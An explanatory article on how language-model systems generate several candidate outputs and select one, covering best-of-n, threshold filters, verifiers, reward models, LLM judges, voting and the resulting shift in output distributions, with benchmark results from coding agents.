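# How language-model systems generate several outputs and choose which one to show

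## What does it mean to generate several outputs and select one?

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A chatbot or coding assistant that runs on such a model can have it write several replies to the same request, score each one, and show the reply with the best score, or show nothing if none scores well enough. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation*, call this "generate-then-rank". Others call it reranking, repeated sampling or best-of-n, where n is the number of replies.

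The model can write different replies to one request because it does not store a single answer. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of ways to get text out of a trained model, treat a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

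p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_{T−1}, x)

A program that always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces the same text each time, while one that draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, almost never repeats a text. Suppose the model assigns one token a probability of 0.9 at every step of a 200-token reply. The chance of drawing exactly that reply is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. Many of the alternatives will be just as good, since a paraphrase of a correct answer is still correct. The distribution of texts that a model would produce without any selection is called its reference distribution.

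The probability a model assigns to a text is only a rough measure of its quality, so the most probable text isn't necessarily the best one to show. Shen and colleagues had a model write 16 candidate summaries of each news article with beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable partial texts as it goes. They compared the summary with the best beam-search score to the one ranked first by a separate scoring method. The summaries this method chose shared slightly more words with the reference summaries, averaging 38.57 on three overlap measures, compared with 37.93 for those with the best beam-search scores.

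### From request to reply

A language model, called the generator, writes several complete texts, called candidates. A fitness function then scores each candidate with a number or a pass/fail verdict, and a selection rule uses the scores to decide what the user sees.

The fitness function can take several forms. A verifier passes or fails each candidate separately, as a test suite does for code. A reward model, trained on human or AI preferences, gives each output a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare candidates. Some systems count votes and choose the most common final answer. Anthropic's researchers experimented with voting, a second model as checker and a learned score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*.

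None of these is what the user cares about. Welleck and colleagues use separate notation for the user's measure of acceptability, the reward function, and the scoring function. Usually nobody can write down the measure of acceptability, so a reward function stands in for it. The scoring function that the system computes often stands in for the reward function in turn. A candidate can therefore score well and still be bad. A bad candidate that the fitness function passes or ranks first is a false positive.

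The last decision is whether to show anything. If no candidate is good enough, a system can abstain, which means showing nothing or passing the request to a person or another system. Its yield is the share of requests that get an output, and its precision is the share of shown outputs that are good. A code editor that offers a suggestion at 30% of the points where it could offer one has a yield of 30%, even if programmers reject some of the suggestions that passed its filter.

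### Ranking, filtering, and doing both

Ranking orders the candidates and selects the top one. In the simplest form, best-of-n, the system generates n candidates and shows the one with the highest score. A threshold filter passes every candidate whose score reaches a set value. The two methods can give different results for the same candidates, because a filter may pass several or none.

In a hypothetical example, somebody asks a household-advice chatbot how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the generator writes five replies. One fitness function rates each reply's quality from 0 to 10, and another rates its safety from 0 to 1.

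| Candidate, in the order the model wrote them | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, but combines bleach with an acidic descaler | 9.1 | 0.42 |
| B: thorough, uses bleach, leaves out ventilation | 8.4 | 0.71 |
| C: advises calling a professional | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| D: diluted bleach, gloves, an open window | 7.8 | 0.86 |
| E: washing-up liquid and a stiff brush | 6.9 | 0.97 |

If the system ranks the candidates only by quality, it shows A, whose mixture gives off chlorine gas. Requiring a safety score of at least 0.80 leaves C, D and E, and the system must still choose among them. If it shows the first candidate that passes, the user gets C, which is safe but almost useless. If it ranks the three by quality, the user gets D. Google's LaMDA chatbot filtered for safety first and then ranked by quality.

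The combined rule's result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.90 the system shows E, at 0.98 it shows C, and at 0.995 it shows nothing. Ranking alone always selects a reply, because it only compares the candidates with each other. If all five replies had recommended the bleach and descaler, ranking would still have put one of them on top. A filter can reject every candidate because it compares each one with a fixed standard.

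Some pipelines rank outputs even though they appear to filter them. A coding system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab generates 10 candidate edits for each software issue, keeps the three that pass the most model-written tests, and sends those to a further selection step. It keeps three edits even when all ten do badly on the tests. *A Hybrid Genetic Algorithm–Large Language Model Framework for Structured Task Optimization* (Feng, Lin and Lau, 2025) combines a strict limit with a graded score by requiring a travel plan to stay under a fixed budget and also having a language model rate it from 1 to 10.

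### Where the term "fitness function" comes from

The term is much older than language models and belongs to evolutionary computation, a field that grew out of attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to simulate evolution on computers. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes the field's most prominent method, the genetic algorithm, which John Holland introduced in the 1960s. It starts with a population of random strings of bits, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. The fitness function scores every string, and strings with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm splices pairs of parents together, flips a few bits at random, and replaces the old population with the offspring. It then scores the new strings and repeats the process, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

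In one of Mitchell's examples, a robot must cross a room and reach the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move, so a 200-bit string encodes a complete route. To score a string, the program has the robot follow the route and measures how far from the exit it ends up. Shorter distances give higher fitness.

*A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) distinguishes the evaluation function from the fitness function. The evaluation function measures how well one string performs, regardless of the others. The fitness function turns that measurement into chances to reproduce relative to the rest of the population. The standard version divides a string's evaluation by the population's average, so a string at 1.36 times the average gets one copy in the pool of parents and a 36% chance of a second. By Whitley's definitions, a chatbot that writes five replies and shows one has only an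 evaluation function, since nothing reproduces. However, people now commonly use "fitness function" for any score that stands in for quality.

The difference in procedure matters more than the difference in words. *An Introduction to Evolutionary Computation* (2011) gives the evolutionary process as a one-line formula:

x[t + 1] = s(v(x[t]))

Here x[t] is the population at time t, v is random variation and s is selection. The output of each round is the input to the next, but best-of-n has only one round. Every candidate is drawn from the same reference distribution, so the fifth is no better on average than the first, and selection can only pick something the model might have written anyway. This is true even at very large scale. Feng and colleagues point out that DeepMind's AlphaCode generated a vast number of programs for each coding problem, then filtered and clustered them, but never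 recombined or mutated them.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, generates and selects programs in a loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and applies it to 67 mathematical problems. The user supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns a number, such as how densely the program packs a set of shapes. The system gives a language model some of the better-scoring programs so far and asks for modified versions. It scores those and includes the best of them in the next request, so a good idea can build on an earlier one. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that in one run on matrix multiplication, the final program took 15 successive mutations. Such a program would be hard to reach in one independent draw.

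If the loop built new candidates only from the current best one, they would all soon resemble it. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve balances performance against diversity when it decides which programs to keep, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues also noticed that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions were more varied, though worse on average.

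The search in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) runs entirely at inference time, meaning while the model is in use, and does not change the model. Selecting an output to display does not change it either. Training on selected outputs, however, changes the model's weights and therefore how it writes afterwards. Shen and colleagues used one ranker for both purposes, to provide rewards during training and to rank 16 candidates when the model was in use.

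### Coverage and precision

In the mould example, the generator wrote a good reply, D, but ranking by quality did not select it. If all five replies had recommended the dangerous mixture, no selection rule could have produced a good answer. These two limits, one in selection and one in generation, need different remedies.

*Reranking Laws for Language Generation* (Farinhas, Li and Martins, 2024) describes two extremes of reranker quality. Suppose the system draws N candidates, each with probability ε of being unacceptable. A perfect reranker puts an acceptable candidate on top whenever there is one, so it fails only if all N are unacceptable, which has probability ε^N if the candidates are independent. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability ε, the same as a single draw. If ε is 30% and N is 5, the perfect reranker fails 0.24% of the time and the random one fails 30% of the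 time. The 0.24% figure is too low in practice because candidates from one model are not really independent, and a request that produces one unacceptable candidate tends to produce more.

Most real scores fall between those extremes, and a score that is only somewhat better than chance may not bring the failure rate to zero, however many candidates are generated. Farinhas and colleagues analyze a reranker whose probability of choosing a candidate declines in even steps from the best candidate to the worst. As N grows, its failure rate approaches ε², which is 9% in this example.

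Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both limits on real tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. They call the first "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. (Papers on abstention sometimes use "coverage" to mean yield.) They use "precision" for the ability to pick out the correct candidate. When a system answers every problem, that ability directly affects the share of its answers that are right, which is precision in the ordinary sense.

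Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, was limited by coverage. On a set of competitive programming problems, none of the eight Pythia models produced a correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem, so even a perfect selector could not have chosen a correct one.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, selection was the weak point. Brown and colleagues gave it 128 competition-style mathematics problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, rose from 79.8% with 100 candidates per problem to 95.3% with 10,000. But the answers selected by voting or a reward model were right only 38.7% of the time with 100 candidates and 39.8% with 10,000. Dividing these figures by coverage shows that the selector's success rate on problems with a correct candidate fell from about 48% to about 42%. The extra candidates included correct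 answers to harder problems, but those answers were rare, and a vote cannot pick a correct answer if some wrong answer appears more often.

A proof checker for the language Lean can reliably determine whether a candidate formal proof is valid, so each gain in coverage is a gain in problems solved. Ordinary mathematical prose has no such checker, and selection results there are poor, but correct solutions may still be distinguishable from incorrect ones. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's solutions to grade-school problems, all of which had reached the answer on file, and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, so a better scorer would have had valid reasoning to detect.

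## What can serve as the scoring function, and how reliable is each kind?

The most reliable scores apply to few tasks. A proof checker is almost never wrong about what it checks, but it only works on formal proofs. The generator's own probabilities are available for any text and take no extra computation, but they are only loosely related to quality. Tests, reward models, LLM judges and votes fall between these two.

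### Proof checkers and other exact checks

A proof in Lean is code. Somebody first writes the theorem as a formal statement, and the generator then writes candidate proofs. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step of each proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems, and the score is pass or fail. A proof that passes is valid however odd it looks and however many candidates failed before it, so a system can draw thousands of candidates and show the first one that passes. Checking a proof usually takes far less compute than generating one.

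The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement as written, but that statement may not be what the user meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem about differences can become trivial or false if its author forgets this. A statement can also be easy to prove because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true only because there are no such primes. Someone therefore has to read the statement, though not the proof. The system must also reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step.

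Exact checks exist outside formal mathematics too. A program can multiply proposed factors together, substitute a solution back into an equation, or add up the prices in a travel plan. These checks are reliable and take little compute, but they often cover only part of what the user wants. For example, a travel plan can meet the budget only because it has the traveller sleep at the airport instead of a hotel.

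### Tests, including tests the model writes

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The score is the number of tests passed, or whether the program passes them all. The score reflects behavior on those inputs only, so wrong code can pass. Correct code can also fail, for instance when a test checks for an exact error message that wasn't in the instructions. Running tests requires a working copy of the software with everything it depends on, and setting that up can take more work than the tests themselves.

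Programmers often have no test yet for the bug they want to fix. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from public Python projects, reproduces this situation. A system choosing among edits cannot see the tests that later determine whether an edit resolved the issue, but it can write its own.

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stanford system that keeps three of 10 edits for a further selection step. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a script that should reproduce the bug, then an edit that should fix it. It revises both over several rounds, after seeing the results of running the script with and without the edit. A useful script must report the bug before the edit and stop reporting it afterwards. Without the second condition, the model could end up with a script that always reports an error.

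The system repeats this process 10 times to get 10 edits and 10 scripts. It runs every script on every edit and counts how many scripts each edit passes. The three edits that pass the most scripts go to a selection run, in which the model can write new scripts to tell them apart, look at the results, and pick one.

CodeMonkeys resolved 57.4% of the 500 issues. It generated at least one correct edit for 69.8% of them, and choosing an edit at random would have resolved 45.8%, so its selection method closed just under half of the gap between random and perfect choice. On about 62 issues, it generated a correct edit but submitted a wrong one.

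Ehrlich and colleagues also tried simpler methods on the same edits. Counting test passes worked better than showing a model all 10 edits and asking it to choose. Having the model choose among only the three edits with the most passes worked better than either. This suggests that the test scripts were good at removing bad edits but less good at separating the last few. The selection run cost $132 of the $2,292 spent on the whole benchmark, although writing the test scripts cost another $440.

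These scripts only try to reproduce the reported bug. An edit that fixes it and breaks something else could pass all 10. CodeMonkeys did not use the projects' existing tests, which might have caught the breakage. Because one model writes both the edits and the scripts, they could also all reflect the same misreading of the issue, and a wrong edit could then get a perfect score.

### Reward models

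Nobody can write a unit test for a sympathetic letter or a clear summary. For tasks like these, developers often train a reward model on comparisons. A person or an AI system sees two replies to a prompt x and marks one as better. Call the preferred reply y_w and the other y_l. The usual training method assumes that the probability of this preference depends on the difference between the two scores, a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model:

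P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score that the reward model computes. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the two replies get equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

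A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. It is trained on labelers' comparisons of replies, and collecting these is the main expense. Scoring a candidate takes a single pass through the text, which is quick compared with writing it. The score predicts which reply the labelers would prefer, so it also reflects any bias they have toward long answers, neat formatting or a confident tone.

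The formula contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every reply to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. This doesn't affect ranking candidates for a single prompt, but a fixed threshold across prompts may not work as intended.

Developers commonly report a reward model's accuracy on pairs, meaning how often it gives the preferred reply the higher score. A reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still be useless for selection. Suppose each prompt has 10 candidates, only one of which is correct, and the reward model always ranks the correct one second. It orders eight of the nine pairs of correct and incorrect candidates properly, an accuracy of 89%, but best-of-10 shows a wrong answer every time. Best-of-n shows only the top-ranked candidate,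 so one wrong candidate with an inflated score is enough to produce a wrong answer.

The choice of test pairs can also make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 98% right on the 80% of pairs that set a good reply against an obviously bad one, and 55% right on the other 20%, where the two replies are similar. Its average is again 89%. A system choosing among candidates that one generator wrote for one prompt will often have to compare similar replies, so the 55% may better predict how well it will do.

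A learned score doesn't have to come from preferences. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a critic for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent (a system in which a language model works through many steps, such as editing files and running commands). The developers had the agent attempt a set of training tasks, then ran unit tests on the finished code. An attempt got 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 if it failed. They passed this result back to the earlier steps with a small discount at each one:

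r_t = γ × r_{t+1}, with γ = 0.99

In a successful attempt with 50 steps, the last step gets a value of 1 and the first gets about 0.61. The developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict these values, so the critic can score an attempt without running any tests. OpenHands resolved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue and 66.4% when the critic chose among five. Wang reports that the trained critic worked better than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

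The OpenHands critic helped less with a different agent. *SWE-World* (2026) tested several scores on attempts by an agent that resolved 55.0% of the issues on its own. With eight attempts per issue, choosing by the critic's score raised this to 59.6%. The project's own verifier, which writes a predicted test report before giving a score, raised it to 68.2%. Writing the report may make the score depend more on what the code would actually do. The verifier may also have had an advantage because the same project built the agent whose attempts it ranked.

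### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the easiest scoring function to set up for a new task because it needs a prompt but no training data. It can grade candidates individually, for example from 1 to 10, or compare them in pairs. Either way, the score reflects how good a candidate appears to the judging model, given its instructions and the evidence available to it. For example, a judge that reads code without running it can only predict what the code does.

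Single grading takes one call per candidate, but grades are often too generous. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models whether research proposals were sound and compared their answers with experts' judgments. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recognized all of the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, the same model caught 55.6% of the same weak proposals but recognized only 74.4% of the sound ones. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) similarly reports that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts on novelty.

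A judge model's leniency is a serious problem for filtering, because the wording of its prompt implicitly sets the threshold for passing. In ranking, leniency that raised every score equally would do no harm, because the order would stay the same. But a lenient judge with only a few possible grades tends to give several candidates the same grade.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured these ties on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long tasks that agents carry out at the command line. When an ordinary judge scored two attempts at the same task, it gave them equal scores 27% of the time. The researchers' solution uses the probabilities that the judging model computes for each possible grade. Instead of taking the most probable grade, they take the average:

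score = Σ p(g) × g, summed over all grades g

Suppose the judge model assigns one attempt a 60% probability of a grade of 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and assigns another attempt 90% and 10% for the same grades. A judge that reports only the most likely grade gives both attempts a 5, while the probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

In one example, two agents had each rewritten a slow database query, but only one had confirmed on the real database that the new query gave the same results as the old one. Over 100 trials, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale ranked the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Averaging over the same five grades ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With 20 grades, the split was 77 to 23. The improvement is smaller than the jump from 12 to 77 suggests, because breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random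 would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times.

Kwok and colleagues also had the judge repeat its evaluation and averaged the results. Accuracy at telling a successful attempt from a failed one rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. They also split the evaluation into three questions: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether the output is in the right format, and whether the logs show signs of errors. Using all three brought accuracy to 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

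Comparing candidates in pairs gives the judge something to measure each one against, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by arranging the candidates in a random ring, comparing only neighbors, and then comparing every candidate with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons. Each comparison still takes a lot of computation, since their standard settings use eight repetitions of three questions.

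The ring also deals with position bias, the tendency to favor a candidate because it comes first or second. Each candidate appears once in each position, so the bias cancels out on average. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that reversing the order of two research proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes this bias but doesn't improve the underlying judgment. The models whose answers changed most with the order tended to be less accurate even after averaging.

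Judges can also favor longer answers and text written by their own model or a closely related one. To test for length bias, researchers can pad an answer with repetition and see whether the verdict changes. To test for self-preference, they can compare how often the judge and people choose the judge's own model's text from the same pairs. Self-preference matters most when the candidates come from different models. If one model wrote them all, every candidate gets the same bonus for style, so it mostly cancels out, but length bias still affects the ranking.

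### Agreement among candidates

Voting requires no second model. In a majority vote, the system extracts the final answer from each candidate, counts how often each answer appears, and shows a candidate with the most common one. If a_i is the final answer of candidate i, the score of an answer a is

votes(a) = number of candidates i with a_i = a

Voting selects the answer the model produces most often. This is evidence of correctness only if correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes scatter enough that no wrong answer is as common. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time. Most candidates are wrong, but with a few dozen of them the correct answer will almost always win. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time because it fails to convert minutes to hours, that answer will probably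 win, and drawing more candidates makes that more likely.

Nearly all the computation goes into generating the candidates. The harder requirement is recognizing when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice questions. For programs, a system can run them on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. It is harder for translations, because two good translations of a paragraph will almost never match word for word.

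Minimum Bayes risk selection extends voting to such texts by replacing exact agreement with a measure of similarity, u. It shows the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others:

score(y_i) = (1/n) × Σ u(y_i, y_j), summed over the n candidates j

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, named after a term in decision theory, picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. The similarity can be a count of shared words or a score from a trained model. If it is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the rule is a majority vote. When the candidates are a fair sample of what the right output might be, this choice has the lowest expected error as measured by the chosen similarity. Sixteen candidates require 120 comparisons if the similarity of two candidates doesn't depend on their order.

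This rule is good at avoiding one-off errors, because a typical translation is usually decent and an unusual one may contain an invented detail. For the same reason, it can reject the best candidate. If only one of 16 summaries includes an important qualification, that summary will tend to score worst.

### The generator's own likelihood

The generator's token probabilities can also score its own candidates with almost no extra computation. The standard score is the sum of their logarithms, which ranks candidates in the same order as the probability of the whole text. Some commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities, so only they can use them.

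Summing the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens favors short replies, because each extra token can only lower the sum. Suppose each token in a 20-token reply has a probability of 0.8, and each token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.9. The sums are −4.5 and −10.5, so the short reply scores higher even though the model was more confident at every step of the long one. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.22 and −0.11, so the long reply scores higher. Neither method is right in general, and dividing can give repetitive replies high scores because repetition is easy to predict.

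Even with a perfect correction for length, the score would measure how predictable the wording is, so a common misconception in familiar words can score higher than an unfamiliar truth. An answer's probability is also split among all the ways of writing it. If a correct answer has a thousand equally natural explanations and a wrong one has a single stock phrase, the stock phrase may be the most probable text even though the correct answer is more probable overall. Voting avoids this second problem because it adds up the candidates that reach the same answer, even when their explanations differ.

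A developer can also ask the generator whether its answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score. The generator is then acting as an LLM judge of its own answer, and it has the same weaknesses as other LLM judges.

### How well coding agents select in 2026

Coding agents provide unusually clear evidence about selection because hidden tests show afterwards whether the system chose well. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved, and the baseline is either a single attempt or a random choice among the candidates.

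| Source | Benchmark | Candidates | Baseline | After selection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues, January 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 45.8 | 57.4 | 69.8 |
| Wang, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 60.6 | 66.4 | – |
| *SWE-World*, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 55.0 | 68.2 | – |
| Kwok and colleagues, July 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
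| Kwok and colleagues, July 2026 | Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 |

The systems used different generators and different numbers of candidates, so the rows can't be used to rank the scoring methods. They do show that better generators have contributed more than better selection. By July 2026, the average single attempt on SWE-bench Verified succeeded more often than either 2025 system did after selection.

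Selection still achieves only part of the possible gain. On Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge attempts by the newer GPT-5.5, and closed 38% of the gap between the score of a single attempt and the score from always choosing the best attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, they chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and closed 25% of the gap. The result was 1.4 percentage points higher than always using the best of the three models, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 76.8% by itself.

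Ehrlich and colleagues got a similar result when they used their selection method to choose among finished edits from five different systems. At least one edit was correct for 80.8% of issues. Random choice scored 60.9% and selection scored 66.2%, which closed about a quarter of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector. The best single system scored 62.8%. One likely reason for the small gain is that good systems agree on the easy issues, so the choice matters only on the hard ones, where the wrong edits are also plausible.

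For a comparison of the scores themselves, the candidates have to stay the same. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) drew 16 edits for each SWE-bench Verified issue from each of two generators and selected among them in five ways. The percentages of issues resolved were:

| Score | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the edits | 33.2 | 47.6 |
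| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an edit written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| A model that classifies each edit | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| A checklist written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |

One percentage point is only five issues, so the small differences may be chance. The tests helped surprisingly little. The result of running code is only as reliable as the tests, and here a model had to write them from a description of the bug. Grading edits against a checklist that an agent had written for that particular issue did better with both generators.

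Coding is a favorable case because programs can be run. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave ten leading models a mixture of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Drawing more attempts raised coverage, but when the agents had to choose one attempt by majority vote or by judging, the extra coverage did not consistently lead to more correct answers.

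### Judging work that has no exact check

Research proposals have no hidden test suite, so Baig and colleagues used expert scores to build their benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

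At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement reached 68% for revised scores in which the researcher was strongly confident. The benchmark uses 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to predict which one that researcher preferred.

Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. The other models ranged down to 41%, and none was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%, based on comparing each preference with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the preference. Often, different researchers had scored the two proposals in a pair.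 On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The benchmark also favors the human researchers, because it contains only pairs on which a researcher felt sure. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

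Fable 5 did much better when the two proposals answered different questions, getting 69% of 74 such pairs right. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right. Those 18 pairs resemble best-of-n, where all the candidates answer the same request. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. In most products, how well a reply answers the request is a large part of its quality, so this weakness may matter less there.

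## How does selection change the distribution of outputs?

Selection uses a score to rank or filter individual candidates. Its effect on a system's replies as a whole can be seen by comparing two distributions for the same prompt. The reference distribution is what users would see if the system always showed its first draw, and the other is what they see after selection. For both a threshold filter and best-of-n, a short calculation gives the second distribution from the first. The calculation works whatever the score measures, even if it measures it badly, provided the candidates are independent draws from one generator.

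### Filtering

Suppose the system draws a candidate, shows it if its score reaches the threshold, and otherwise discards it and draws again. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes output y, and w the probability that a random candidate passes. If y passes, the system shows it on the first draw with probability p(y). It shows y on the second draw if the first candidate failed and the next one is y, which has probability (1 − w) × p(y), and so on. Adding up all the draws gives

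q(y) = p(y) × [1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …] = p(y) / w

for outputs that pass, and zero for the rest. This is the reference distribution conditioned on passing. If a quarter of candidates pass, each passing output becomes four times as likely, and the system needs four draws on average (1/w). If it gives up after four failures and shows nothing, the outputs it does show still follow the same distribution, but its yield is only 68%.

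If one output was twice as likely as another before filtering and both pass, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Conditioning on passing the filter is the only method that keeps all these ratios, according to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025). A common shortcut changes them by setting a banned word's probability to zero at every step instead of discarding finished replies that contain it. Suppose half of all replies start with opening A and half with opening B, and the banned word appears later in 90% of A replies and 10% of B replies. Discarding the replies that contain it leaves five A replies for every 45 B replies, so 10% of shown replies start with A. Blocking the word as the model writes leaves that share at 50%, because the model has already chosen its opening by the time the block takes effect.

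KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved:

KL = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all outputs y

The logarithm measures how much more likely selection made each output, and the sum averages this over the outputs shown. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats. For a filter, q(y)/p(y) equals 1/w for every output shown, so the KL divergence is −log w. For a filter that passes a quarter of candidates (w = 1/4), this is 1.39 nats, or two bits.

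In the banned-word example, discarding finished replies that contain the word gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference distribution, while blocking the word gives 1.20. Discarding gives the lower figure because it produces the reference distribution conditioned on passing, which Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, explain has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any distribution that contains only passing outputs.

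A large KL divergence is a concern only because most scores leave out something users want. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a small divergence as desirable because it implies that the generator largely keeps its other abilities. They also show how to estimate a filter's divergence by counting draws. For a request that took M draws, the developer computes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if the first candidate passed. The average of this sum over many requests estimates the KL divergence, so the developer doesn't need to know the pass rate or any output's probability.

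### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has no cut-off, so the probability of showing y depends on how y compares with everything else the generator might write. Let F(y) be the chance that a random candidate scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n candidates score at most as high as y with probability F(y)^n. This includes the cases where all of them score strictly lower, which have probability F⁻(y)^n and in which y is not among the candidates. Subtracting those cases gives

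q(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

This assumes that no two different outputs have the same score. Beirami and colleagues illustrate it with a generator that has only three possible outputs, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. With four candidates, the formula gives the following shares, next to those of a filter that rejects only the worst output:

| Output | No selection | Best-of-4 | Filter |
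|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 14.3% |

Best-of-4 occasionally shows the worst output, when all four candidates are the worst one. The filter never shows the worst output, but it shows the best one much less often than best-of-4 does, because it stops as soon as it draws the middle one.

A real generator has an enormous number of possible replies, most of them very improbable. If their scores practically never tie, the formula becomes simpler. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below y, so that u is 0.95 for an output at the 95th percentile. Best-of-n then multiplies the probability of y by

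n × u^(n−1)

With four candidates, selection makes outputs above the 63rd percentile more likely and the rest less likely. An output at the 95th percentile becomes 3.4 times as likely, one at the median half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile 0.004 times as likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs shown. Among those outputs, log u averages −1/n, which gives

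KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

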